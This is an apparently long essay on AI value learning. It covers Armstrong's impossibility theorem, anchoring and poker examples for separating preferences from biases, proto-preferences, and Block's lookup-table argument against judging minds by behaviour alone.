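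Psychologists disagree about how an anchor enters a person's decision. According to the traditional account, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, which resembles a number that enters at the final step. According to a rival account, people look for reasons why the anchor might be right, and those reasons influence their answer. This is closer to a number that enters through similarity. In an experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe, Mussweiler and Strack asked people about the average price of a German car. People who had seen a high anchor were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" than words such as "Golf", and a low anchor reversed the pattern.

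Both accounts are in doubt. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* recommends discarding the current version of the adjustment account, and it cites a 2021 paper by Bahník entitled *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. So nobody can yet draw the right diagram for a real buyer. But neither account requires people to enjoy naming prices close to the anchor, which gives some support to the common view that anchoring is a bias.

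### Would enough inputs reveal the wiring?

The reader of the February 2018 post who thought that inner differences always show up in behaviour was talking about these four wirings. The reader suspected that the wirings seem different to us only because we expect them to produce different behaviour in some other situation, and doubted that a difference that never showed up in behaviour would be worth caring about.

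This is a good objection to any realistic version of the toy buyer. Suppose something dulls her feelings for an afternoon, so that the emotion module returns zero whatever it receives. The number will then stop affecting her prices if it enters through emotion, but if it enters through need, a change from 8 to 80 will still raise her price by $18. So once dulled feelings count as a possible input, the two wirings no longer produce the same policy, and a learner that saw her prices on such an afternoon could tell them apart without looking inside her.

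Armstrong replied that a few almost irrelevant cross-connections would make the wirings much harder to tell apart. That is a good reason to collect brain scans as well, but not to give up algorithmic equivalence. If behaviour would eventually reveal every difference that matters, an extensional method with the complete policy could find them all, and scans would only be a quicker way to the same answer. Armstrong needs to violate algorithmic equivalence only for procedures that give the same output for every possible input. He did mention an extreme case, in which an algorithm runs a self-contained world that never affects its output. Algorithmic equivalence would make that world irrelevant. Many people would care what happened in it, but that wouldn't tell us what the algorithm as a whole values.

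### Number, rudeness and taste

The four wirings concern a single influence on price, but in *Three anchorings* Armstrong compares three influences on the price of chocolates: a number the buyer has just considered, a rude seller, and the taste of the chocolates. In each case, two situations differ in one detail and the price changes. Armstrong didn't run the experiment, but he expects almost everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and almost nobody to say this about taste, since "taste" is practically another word for preference. He expects rudeness to fall in between, because it doesn't change the chocolates but may be fair to consider when dealing with people. He wants a value learner to be able to draw the same distinctions before it infers people's preferences from their choices.

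In February 2019 Armstrong offered a model that separates the influence of a random number from a taste for nuts. An agent H watches a film scene and then says how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character wondering what to pay for the bar spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. H offers £1 if the wheel lands on £0.01 or the bar has no nuts, and £3 if the wheel lands on £100 or the bar has nuts. Judging by its prices, the wheel and the nuts matter equally to H.

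Inside H are two components. The *modeller* works out which facts about the situation are important, and the *assessor* puts a price on the bar. Both receive the film and the question. H then produces its price in four steps:

1. The film and the question reach both components.
2. The modeller sends the assessor the question, together with any facts it treats as important.
3. The assessor returns a price.
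4. The modeller announces that price.

When the film shows the wheel, H's modeller sends only the question. The wheel still changes the price because the assessor has also seen the film. When the film shows the bar being eaten, the modeller sends the question and whether there are nuts. Armstrong adds a normative assumption, α, that important variables the modeller does not pass on are irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under α, the effect of the wheel is a bias. The taste for nuts is probably a preference, since the modeller did pass on whether there are nuts.

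Armstrong also describes a second agent, H′, that makes the same offers but whose modeller does the reverse:

| Film scene | Offers by both agents | H's modeller sends | H′'s modeller sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel lands on £0.01 or £100 | £1 or £3 | The question | The question and the result of the spin |
| Bar has no nuts or has nuts | £1 or £3 | The question and whether there are nuts | The question |

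For H′, α gives the opposite results. Paying more after a high spin is now probably a preference, and paying more for nuts is a bias. Armstrong accepts both results, though he wouldn't call H′ human. H and H′ have the same policy within the model, so no extensional method could give different results for them.

### Do the assumptions only restate the verdicts?

Armstrong concedes in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* that looking inside the buyer doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, which applies to algorithms as well as planners, by the same proof. An algorithm can take any reward function as input, ignore it and run the buyer's complete code, which reproduces her behaviour and every step of her reasoning. Each planner corresponds to a class of algorithms with the same input-output map. If we know which of these algorithms is running, we know more about her, but we still don't know which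 part of the code, if any, represents what she wants.

He therefore still needs a normative assumption, but hopes a fairly light one will do. For the toy buyer, he suggests a definition that would split any algorithm into modules, identify noise such as n in the need module, and attribute it to the planner instead of the reward function. He calls this philosophically unsatisfactory and asks what principled reason there is for it, other than that it gives the right answer in this one case.

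There may be such a reason. Need and similarity both estimate something we can check independently. We can count how often the buyer uses her new keyboard, and we can look up what similar keyboards cost. A social security number predicts neither, so when it changes those estimates it makes them less accurate. We could then assume that whatever makes an estimate of a fact less accurate is not part of what a person values. This assumption isn't specific to anchoring and would apply equally to a buyer who misreads a label. It doesn't settle whether a feeling that isn't an estimate of anything is part of what she values. To apply it, somebody must also establish that a module is estimating a fact, which depends on what the module means as well as how it is connected.

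The 2019 assumption also does more than repeat the verdicts that Armstrong wanted. A rule that classed random numbers as biases and tastes as preferences would treat H and H′ alike, whereas α treats them differently. α also gives sensible answers about rudeness, which the 2019 model leaves out. Ruth counts an unpleasant exchange as part of what she is paying for, so her modeller would pass the seller's rudeness on to her assessor. Paul's modeller would send only the question about the chocolate, and the rudeness would reach his assessor through his mood. Under α, Ruth's lower offer probably reflects a preference and Paul's is a bias, which matches how we described them.

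These successes are limited evidence because the agents' designers decided what each modeller would pass on, and real buyers' modellers may pass on different variables. The business students had to consider their digits explicitly as a price before they named their own, and the participants who thought their social security numbers were informative had a reason to keep the number in mind. If their modellers passed the number on as a clue to what the product was worth, α would no longer rule it out as a preference, and Armstrong's reading of variables that *are* passed on would make it a likely one, when it would actually reflect a false belief. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to know whether the buyer cares about a variable for its own sake or treats it as evidence of something else. She might even take nuts as a sign of an expensive brand.

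α can also discard things that people do value. Suppose a woman always enjoys chocolate with nuts more but has never noticed that the nuts are what she likes. Her modeller doesn't list them, so α treats the extra pound she pays as a bias. A system that followed α would buy her the plain bar and save the money, and she would enjoy it less without knowing why. Armstrong's model allows for no such buyer, because it assumes that the modeller lists all the key variables. It also gives the learner structured white-box access, since it takes for granted that labels such as "modeller" and "key variable" are correct.

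## Alice at the card table

The buyers' modules all had labels, such as "need" or "assessor". In 2018 Armstrong used the example of a poker player called Alice to ask how anyone could know that such labels are right.

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has four tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which would give him a straight flush. He has played the whole hand with great confidence and has just raised the bet. Alice can't afford to raise again, so she can either *call* (match his bet and compare cards) or *fold* (give up the pot).

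Based on the cards alone, Alice is almost certain to win. She can see seven cards, so Bob's two come from the other 45, and only one of the 990 possible pairs beats her. But Bob's manner suggests he may well have that pair.

An observer doesn't know which of these considerations persuades Alice, or what she wants. She may want to win money. Xavier O'Rourke, who developed the example, suggested that she may instead want to seduce Bob, and hope that if he wins he will be in a good mood later in the evening. In that case she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

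| Alice's goal | Trusts her cards and expects to win | Trusts Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Win money | Call | Fold |
| Lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

If Alice wants to lose, she folds when she thinks she has the winning hand, because folding gives Bob the pot. If she thinks he has the straight flush, she calls, because she then loses the extra bet as well. So a call means that she either wants money and expects to win, or wants to lose and expects to lose. We can't work out her goal or her belief from the call alone, but if we knew one, we could infer the other.

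### The poker algorithm

Armstrong wrote Alice's reasoning as a short program:

```
alice_poker(alice_cards, board, bob_behaviour):
    P_win = a × h1(alice_cards, board) + (1 − a) × h2(bob_behaviour)
    if P_win > 0.5: return "call"
    else: return "fold"
```

The heuristic h1 estimates Alice's chance of winning by assuming that Bob's cards are random, and h2 estimates it from how Bob behaves. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much she relies on each. Here h1 is 989/990, or about 0.999. If Bob's confidence brings h2 down to 0.2, she calls when a is above roughly 0.38 and folds otherwise. Replacing ">" with "<" gives an Alice who wants to lose. The four cells of the table pair each sign with either a = 1, where she trusts only her cards, or a = 0, where she trusts only Bob's behaviour.

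The threshold of 0.5 is a simplification. If the pot holds £100 and a call costs £20, calling gains £100 with probability P and loses £20 with probability 1 − P, so a player who wants only money should call whenever P is above one in six. Anyone who concludes from this program that Alice wants only money must also attribute a bias to her, because she folds hands that she should play.

Two of these programs can make the same move in this hand and still be easy to tell apart over an evening. The money-seeker with a = 1 ignores Bob's behaviour, and the loser with a = 0 ignores her own cards. If Alice has a weak hand and Bob is just as confident, the money-seeker folds and the loser calls. To get two Alices who agree on every hand, we have to reverse the estimate and the sign together:

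call if P_win > 0.5

call if 1 − P_win < 0.5

These conditions are true in exactly the same cases, so an extensional method must assign both Alices the same values. If we read "1 − P_win" as Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, she has her chances backwards and calls when she expects to lose. But we could equally read it as her estimate of *Bob's* chance, and then she is an ordinary money-seeker who calls when he is unlikely to win. We can see from the code that the two programs differ by one line, but not whether that line changes what Alice wants.

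### What a module means

Armstrong raised this difficulty himself, warning readers partway through his description of the program to start worrying about its suggestive names. He thought h1 was fairly safe. It rises as Alice's hand gets better compared with a random hand, so it can hardly be measuring anything except the strength of her cards. But all we know about h2 is that it moves with Bob's apparent confidence. (Armstrong's text has it rising with his confidence, but an estimate of Alice's chances would have to fall.)

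Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer and takes his confidence as a sign of a poor hand. A low value of h2 then corresponds to her expecting to win. The program with ">" and a = 0 still makes her fold, but now she folds in order to lose. The code is unchanged, so the earlier conclusion about what Alice wanted depended on the name "h2" and its description.

In the terms of *Learning human preferences*, we have white-box access to Alice but lack the tags. Armstrong disagrees with the philosophers who conclude that no amount of structure can determine what an algorithm's symbols mean. He thinks that only a few interpretations will make sense if the structure is rich enough and the agent deals successfully with the real world. His example is an artificial neuron that activates for photographs of dogs, including ones very unlike those in its training data. Such a neuron has at least a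 superficial connection to the concept "dog".

He suggests looking at how h2 learns. Suppose it returns 0.2 when Bob is confident, and Bob then turns over a very strong hand. If h2 estimates Alice's chance of winning, a sensible update would lower the figure for the next time Bob is confident. If it estimates Bob's chance, the figure should go up. We could also look at its inputs. If h2 took in Alice's cards and the board as well, and rose when her cards improved, it would behave like an estimate of her chances.

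Both tests assume that Alice learns and reasons reasonably well. To see what happens if she doesn't, Armstrong moved her to Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to direct a teammate to certain words on the table. Four words are left: "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". Bob wants Alice to choose "Dolphin", so he says "Aquatic" and adds that the clue covers one card. Alice runs this program:

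```
alice_codenames(codewords, bob_wordmap, bob_word):
    return the w in codewords with the smallest bob_wordmap(w, bob_word)
```

The function bob_wordmap is supposed to measure how far apart two words are in Bob's mind. Alice's version wrongly puts "Aquatic" closest to "New York", which is on the coast, so she picks "New York". Her learning is worse still, because every new piece of evidence moves the map further from how Bob thinks. For example, if the map began with "New York" at a distance of 3 from "Aquatic" and "Dolphin" at 4, learning that the answer was "Dolphin" might move "Dolphin" out to 5.

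Judging by its updates alone, the function seems to measure closeness rather than distance. Armstrong remarks that the name "Negative_Bob_wordmap" would fit it better. If that name is right, Alice is choosing the word she thinks is furthest from Bob's meaning, so she is trying to lose.

Now suppose the wordmap is part of a larger component, Bob_model. Alice uses Bob_model whenever she thinks about what Bob will do, it becomes active whenever she sees him, and the wordmap clearly works as a wordmap in other contexts. Armstrong thinks we might then say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

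Internal structure can distinguish Alice from a saboteur who makes exactly the same guesses. The saboteur's program would consult an accurate map of Bob's associations and then deliberately choose a wrong word, a step that Alice's program lacks. But to call Alice incompetent, we have to give more weight to what the component does elsewhere than to how it updates, and neither her code nor her guesses establish that we should.

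### An Alice who isn't human

The obvious objection to the poker example is that we could also watch Alice outside this hand. Armstrong's first reply was that this might not help much. Alice might mainly want money but still accept Bob as a consolation prize, or she might want Bob but have played hard all evening because she thought he would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent. People also have strong reasons to lie about both poker and sex. We could let Alice raise as well as call and fold, but she could then have more theories about how Bob would respond and more motives, including a mixture of love and money.

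By December 2018 he had partly conceded the point. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post subtitled "non-human Alice", he accepts that we would expect to learn what she wants from how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. Such evidence would distinguish A_m, who wants money, from A_♡, who wants Bob. The two make the same move in this hand but behave differently in other situations.

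Armstrong then adds A′_m, who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as A_m does, and A′_♡, who wants money but acts exactly as A_♡ does. The impossibility theorem guarantees that both are possible. Armstrong calls them perfectly plausible agents who "just aren't 'human'" by our models of what being human means.

If A′_m loves Bob, something inside her must make that true, because A_m does and says all the same things. Perhaps one module ranks outcomes by how close they bring her to Bob, and another predicts the effects of her actions so badly that she always expects taking his money to make him love her. If there is nothing like this inside her, and we have only stipulated that she loves him, it is hard to see what a value learner would be missing.

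The example of non-human Alice won't persuade someone who accepts algorithmic equivalence. They can say that A_m and A′_m want the same thing, and that the odd machinery in A′_m is a roundabout way of wanting money. Unless we already think that internals can determine what someone wants, the example doesn't show that extensional methods give the wrong answer.

Armstrong drew a different lesson, about the people watching Alice. We dismiss A′_m at once because we share assumptions about people. Those assumptions make Armstrong optimistic about value learning, which he describes as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract those assumptions instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

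An observer without those assumptions might go badly wrong. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that, for anyone who lacks human machinery for empathy, "everyone is rational" is a simpler explanation of human behaviour than ours. In the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, a commenter proposed that aliens could infer our preferences from how we spend energy. The reply was that they might conclude we don't want to be rich, since we leave so many opportunities for profit untouched. If the aliens pointed out an opportunity to somebody and she took it, that would suggest she hadn't noticed it before. But it is difficult to work out what people have noticed.

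Rohin Shah thought Armstrong was overstating this. In an exchange in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong doubts that a person could help a sufficiently alien being without a theory of how its mind works, because she would only project human assumptions onto it. Shah replied that her first job would be to learn that theory, and that he would be surprised if a very intelligent person couldn't, despite the impossibility theorem. Labelled examples are one way to teach an outsider. Someone who often hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping" will learn roughly what the word means from the noises, loose belts and slipped gears that go with it. Aliens might learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, though some borderline cases would be unclear.

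A commenter on *Learning human preferences* went further and suggested that an AI might develop our notion of preferences without such help, because the notion is so useful for prediction. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, someone who has separated what the teams want from how they play needs very little extra information to describe the next period. Armstrong answered that our theory of mind makes this separation easy for *us*, and he thought it was worth testing whether it would be easy for a different kind of system.

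He describes an optimistic case in which a few assumptions, such as that red faces and shouting mean anger, are enough for an algorithm to learn human theory of mind and sort a brain into sensible modules. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm can't separate them even with many examples.

### Are proto-preferences any easier to find?

A commenter on the non-human Alice post asked how anyone could carry out Armstrong's plan to extract people's assumptions without already having a working value learner, and why the assumptions should be easier to learn than the values. Armstrong replied that the assumptions are more useful, because learning how people infer values lets you work out anybody's values, not just one person's. He also thought that these methods of inference were part of the definition of human values, because there are no ready-made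 "human values" in the world to learn.

The commenter didn't think this made the problem conceptually easier. Suppose I think you have values X, but with more time and information I would conclude that you have values Y. A system that copies my present way of judging you will conclude that you have values X. Armstrong asked what it meant to say that somebody "actually" has values Y. The commenter could define this only roughly, as what one would conclude after long reflection, but firmly rejected any design that would act on X just because someone's current models implied it.

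In response, Armstrong set out a plan in which the system first finds proto-preferences in the human brain, then combines them in a way that respects *meta-preferences* (preferences about which preferences to have). He said the theorem made the first step necessary, because "we need to have some definition of preferences that isn't behavioural". The theorem doesn't prove that much, since a normative assumption can be about behaviour alone. Armstrong shared the fear that relying on momentary judgements could block moral improvement, but pointed out that "I want everyone to live happy worthwhile lives" is also a proto-preference. He was very reluctant to discard any proto-preferences. If a person's meta-preferences would overrule some of them, he preferred to keep those and give them a very low weight.

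The commenter found this approach reasonable but thought it had a basic problem, because proto-preferences are no more identifiable than preferences. Learning how people infer each other's proto-preferences would not help either, since those methods are just as hard to identify. Armstrong agreed that extracting people's assumptions was no easier than finding their proto-preferences, and admitted that he had phrased the original claim poorly. But he thought that both could be done, and that neuroscience already offered some insight. The commenter asked what that was, and said the impossibility results "apply word-for-word to this case".

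Armstrong then defined proto-preferences more exactly in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. A proto-preference is a person's model of a real or imagined situation, together with a label such as "better", "worse" or "good" that she gives to an action or outcome in it. He said this gets around the theorem by looking inside the algorithm, where two agents with the same policy can have different proto-preferences, and by adding the normative assumption that proto-preferences, properly combined, correspond to what the agent really prefers.

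I think that answer depends almost entirely on the normative assumption. Armstrong had conceded months earlier that the theorem's proof applies to algorithms too, so looking at a person's internal models isn't enough by itself. If we accept that good and bad labels in a person's models indicate her values, the remaining question is whether anyone can find the models and the labels.

The commenter addressed that question in the next reply, calling the definition "usefully specific" but objecting that it relied on phrases such as "my models" and "my valence tags" (a valence tag is a good or bad label), which have no rigorous definition. If I model you, I am in a sense running a small copy of you in my head. That copy may contain models and tags of its own, and they shouldn't count as mine. To play well against Bob, for example, Alice has to represent the fact that he wants to win, so her head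 contains a model in which "Bob wins this hand" has the tag "good". A system that mistook this tag for her own would conclude that she wants to lose.

There were other worries about what a system could do with the models once it had them:

- A person's map of her situation describes where *she* is, and the system will be somewhere else. It needs her way of making maps and tagging them more than it needs any one map.
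- If the system copies her mistaken ideas about engineering, it won't be able to do much better than she could by operating it herself.
- A system that searches through far more actions than she ever would is going to reach strange cases where her models give bad answers.
- Her models work together with her senses, tools and social life, and may mean little without them.

The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say no if asked whether anyone could find these models in a brain within ten years. The methods weren't good enough and weren't improving very fast. Even so, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other at the time.

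Armstrong answered most of these worries by considering a small model, "If someone is drowning, I should help them." Terms such as "someone" and "help" stand for complicated categories that are clear in the middle and unclear at the edges. A system could treat the preference as strong in clear cases and weaker towards the edges, where meta-preferences would matter more. He expected the thought to break down further into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit for helping them". The system should therefore try to enable the person to make the rescue, and step in if she can't, using whatever technology it has. It wouldn't share her limitations, because her concern isn't limited to what she can do.

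He was fairly sure that brain research could establish, for example, that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. But he admitted that he might have been "a bit glib" and that this was still closer to science fiction. He hoped that in the meantime the definition would be useful even to a system that relied on what people say, because it would explain when that method fails, such as when we expect someone to lie.

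Armstrong didn't address the problem of the copy of you inside my head. He said he didn't think reflexes embody values at all, although a person's attitude to her own reflexes is a valid meta-preference. Elsewhere he has listed reactions that involve no internal model, including vertigo, some fear responses, reactions to pain, and lust. He compares them to Q-learning, a technique in which a machine learns a score for each action from experience without learning to predict what the action will lead to. This is awkward in Alice's case, because if her interest in Bob is plain lust, she has no proto-preference for him under the definition until she imagines the rest of the evening and thinks it would be good.

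A commenter separately compared the plan to learning a model of people's mistakes, and asked where the data would come from. Any behaviour one could collect is part of the full human policy, which the theorem already assumes the learner has. Armstrong replied that in the poker algorithms, the extra information was the internal structure, which isn't part of the policy. This is a fair answer for a program whose author has told us what h1 and h2 are for, but for a brain it depends on solving the problem of labels, which Armstrong had raised himself.

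### The 2019 agenda and after

In 2019, Armstrong built the two-step plan into a research agenda, version 0.9. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that the system sorts a person's partial preferences, the agenda's term for proto-preferences, by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. It combines them from the top down and updates its procedure after each level. This produces a utility function over world-histories, which assigns a number to every possible complete course of events.

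Suppose Alice thinks it would be good to win £100 and to please Bob, but would rather not be someone who throws games to make people like her. The system would first use her preference about what kind of person to be to reduce the weight of any wish to lose on purpose. It would then weigh the money against Bob's company. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes the agenda as having the AI do most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the right assumptions, definitions and methods.

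In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong still called working out human preferences his "grand project". By 2022 he was concentrating on *concept extrapolation*, the problem of extending a concept to situations unlike those in which a system learned it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he called it the "very center" of AI alignment. Some extensions are trivial, such as recognising that a car in a slightly different colour is still a car. But if a system's whole picture of the world changes, it can be very unclear how an old concept should apply. He worried that AI systems might at some point become much better at extending their abilities to new situations than at extending their goals.

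The worry about strange cases had come up under the non-human Alice post, and Armstrong's answer about the edges of "someone is drowning" was an early attempt to address it. In his later, more definite proposal, the AI generates several candidate extensions of its reward data, making sure to include some that people could survive, and a further step selects among them. This method starts from reward data that somebody has already supplied, so nobody has to find Alice's models in her brain or decide which of the tags there are hers.

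## A lookup table that behaves like a person

Someone who accepts algorithmic equivalence can easily say that the non-human Alice wants money if she acts in every situation like a woman who wants money. The same reasoning is harder to accept for the machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). This machine replies sensibly to anything anyone types, but it looks up every reply in a table instead of working it out.

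Block was attacking a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so he strengthened the definition by removing the judge and defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers writes a reply to every possible opening remark, then a reply to everything the judge might say next, and so on until the hour runs out. When the judge types something, the machine follows the matching branch of this tree and types the reply stored there. Block suggests that the programmers make the replies convincing by imagining a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha.

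The programmers could also have the machine imitate Ruth, the chocolate buyer who dislikes rude sellers. If the judge asks why she offered one seller less, the machine types that his manners were part of what she was paying for. Block admits that programmers wouldn't duplicate a real person by guessing at replies, but he supposes that they could use a psychological theory of her. He also extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. If a person's senses register a limited amount of detail, only finitely many streams of sights and sounds can reach her in a given time. The programmers could list Ruth's response to each, and a robot with that table would do whatever she would do.

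Block thinks such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

His argument is about thought and reason, but it also applies to values if wanting something requires some thought about it. Nothing in the robot compares a polite exchange with a rude one. But it has Ruth's policy, so an extensional method must assign it Ruth's reward function.

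Block thought behaviourist accounts of desire had already been refuted. What a person does about a desire depends on what else she believes and wants, so different combinations of mental states can produce the same behaviour. A perfect actor who cared nothing for courtesy, but wanted above all to seem to care, could make every offer Ruth makes and give every explanation she gives. Block meant his machine to show that intelligence can also be perfectly faked. Intelligence had looked like an exception, because anything that could fake it perfectly would apparently have to be intelligent.

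### The case for going by behaviour

Suppose that Ruth's mind runs on a computer, which sorts her memories with quicksort, and an engineer replaces the quicksort program with mergesort. Ruth will behave exactly as she would have before, and it would be absurd to suggest that she might have stopped caring about courtesy. Programmers make such replacements all the time, and optimising compilers make them automatically. Some replacements store results in advance instead of calculating them each time. If no single replacement changes what Ruth wants, a long series of them shouldn't either, even if it ends in a lookup table.

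A difference that no test could reveal, not even Ruth's own introspection, is also suspect. Suppose the engineer replaced her decision procedure with Paul's and she noticed a change. She could mention it, and then the two procedures would have different outputs. If they are fully equivalent, she can never report the change, act on it, or even hesitate because of it. Someone who says her values have changed anyway has to explain why anyone, including Ruth, should care.

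Judging intelligence by internal processing also risks chauvinism. Block quotes Michael Dummett's view that a Martian or a robot could have as much claim to know a language as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. Block partly agrees. If we had traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, it would be crude to call them unintelligent on discovering that they process information differently. But psychologism can count many kinds of processing as intelligent, as long as it rules out at least one.

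Some philosophers, known as *interpretationists*, tie beliefs and desires to behaviour as a matter of principle. They hold, roughly, that to have a belief or desire is to be open to an interpretation that makes good sense of what one does. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett are all interpretationists, but they don't all support extensional methods to the same degree.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts from what a speaker does and which sentences she accepts in which circumstances, and who must find her largely rational and largely right. He held that such an interpreter, if fully informed, could learn everything there is to learn about her beliefs. But in 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would move and talk as he did, but he denied that it would have thoughts, because it had no history of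 contact with the things its words seemed to refer to. So for Davidson, two beings can have the same policy and different attitudes.

Lewis offers even less support. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he asked how all the physical facts about a person, including those inside the skull, determine what that person believes and wants. He also defined mental states by their causes and effects, including their effects on each other.

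Dennett comes closest to an extensional view. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Ruth's table passes that test. But at a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's argument by proposing a condition on what happens inside the machine.

### Replies to Block

Dennett proposed that replying sensibly counts as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every extra remark, and artificial intelligence researchers often described intelligence as a way of coping with that explosion. Block answered that Dennett's condition supports his own view, because it makes intelligence depend on internal processing. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system has to avoid the explosion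 altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only delay it for long enough. If delaying it for long enough is sufficient, some version of the table might qualify too.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* also describes a robot that the condition doesn't rule out. Its computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves the robot as you would move. Simulating another hour means solving the same equations again, which needn't cause a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks this robot arguably isn't intelligent either, but he admits his argument is incomplete.

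*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar condition into a score. For a table, the score is the base-two logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the number of bits the table stores. A table with 1,024 entries of 8 bits each scores 10/8,192, or about 0.001. Doubling the entries adds 1 to the top of the fraction but doubles the bottom, so bigger tables score lower, however convincing their replies. A shorter program with the same outputs would score higher, so the measure isn't extensional, meaning that it doesn't depend on outputs alone.

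Another reply to Block is that nobody could build the table. The same paper calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries. Block himself roughly estimates 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that people aren't tables of this kind. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) derives this from the sizes involved, because people can hold a conversation and no feasible table could.

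The size of the table also affects what an observer can infer from behaviour. A system with limited memory that replies sensibly to a vast range of remarks must be calculating at least some of its replies. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses behavioural evidence to ask whether language models work by looking up answers. It argues that the tests can't strictly diagnose how the models work, but make the lookup view highly implausible in the cases it discusses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats Block's machine as the hypothesis to rule out, and concludes that rejecting it still depends on studying how the models learn and their internal workings. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) also treats behavioural tests as evidence about inner processes, but grants that a robot with a table of one person's responses could pass some of them,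 such as a test of whether it understands that others can have false beliefs.

Another objection is that the table doesn't behave like a person. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares its answers to love poetry that a suitor recites while someone else whispers him the words. The objection has some force, since we often classify behaviour by its cause. Block himself points out elsewhere that the movements someone makes when throwing might be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause.

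But this reply can't help an extensional method, because describing a policy's actions by the thoughts behind them already puts internal facts into the policy. Ruth and her table still match if we describe their actions as sounds and movements.

If the table wants nothing, an extensional method is wrong about the table, though it may still be right about Ruth. The table is a complete record of what she would do, so a system could learn as much about her from it as from watching her. But it would be a mistake to spend money on sparing the table an unpleasant exchange. Block's machine shows that two procedures can share a policy when only one of them has values, but it isn't an example of two people who share a policy and have different values.

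### Which functionalism?

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong conceded that using people's internal models violates "some version of functionalism", but he didn't say which. The version it violates concerns only inputs and outputs, and is hard to distinguish from behaviourism. Philosophers of mind usually mean something else by functionalism, which Block defines as the view that mental states can be defined by their *causal roles*: what causes them, which other mental states they lead to, and what behaviour results.

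Causal roles can distinguish Ruth from Paul. Rudeness lowers Ruth's offer through a judgement about the exchange and Paul's through a bad mood, so the states between input and output have different causes and effects. The table has no such states, because it only searches for a reply and returns the one it finds.

A causal-role functionalist can therefore use internal models and still hold that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. If engineers replaced each of Ruth's neurons with a chip that did the same job, her judgement about the seller would keep its role, and she would still value courtesy. The same would be true if they replaced the program that sorts her memories, as long as her thoughts about the seller kept their causes and effects.

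Block also doubts causal-role functionalism. He imagines a robot in which a crowd of tiny people perform the functions of a person's mental states, and suspects that the robot has no mind. Some functionalists had replied that internal differences can't matter unless they affect what the robot would do. The lookup table is a counterexample to that reply. Functionalists can still reply that the robot's internal states have the right causal roles, unlike the table's.

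### Between the same outputs and the same code

Causal-role functionalism suggests a middle position, on which two procedures count as the same when they have the same causal structure, whatever names their parts carry. We can make this more exact. Call A and B *structurally equivalent* if we can pair each part of A with a part of B, and each state of a part with a state of its partner, so that

- the same parts affect each other in both procedures;
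- the same input always puts partners into paired states;
- the outputs are the same.

Structural equivalence is finer than algorithmic equivalence, because it separates Ruth from her table, but coarser than requiring identical code, because renaming a variable makes no difference. Armstrong seems to want something like it. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he says that his conclusions about the toy buyer shouldn't change if somebody swapped the labels on her emotion and similarity modules. He would work out the labels from what each module does in other circumstances, such as whether it always consults memories of similar goods.

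The two agents who priced chocolate after a film, H and H′, are not structurally equivalent. In H, the message from the modeller to the assessor is the same whether the wheel lands on £0.01 or £100. In H′ it differs, so we can't pair the messages in H with those in H′. But the two poker programs that call "if P_win > 0.5" and "if 1 − P_win < 0.5" are equivalent, since we can pair every estimate p in one with 1 − p in the other. If one of those Alices wants to win and the other wants to lose, the difference must come from something outside this structure.

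A comparison of two systems should match their parts, not just their overall states. In *Algorithmic Similarity*, LukasM (2019) sketches an argument that a bucket of water has so many possible states that somebody could almost certainly group them to mirror any system, including a human brain. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a test that would exclude such groupings. It compares the full histories of intermediate steps in two programs. The programs run the same algorithm if a simple procedure can turn any part of one history into the corresponding part of the other with much less work than running the program from the beginning. LukasM worried that the answer might depend on how somebody chose to describe the water.

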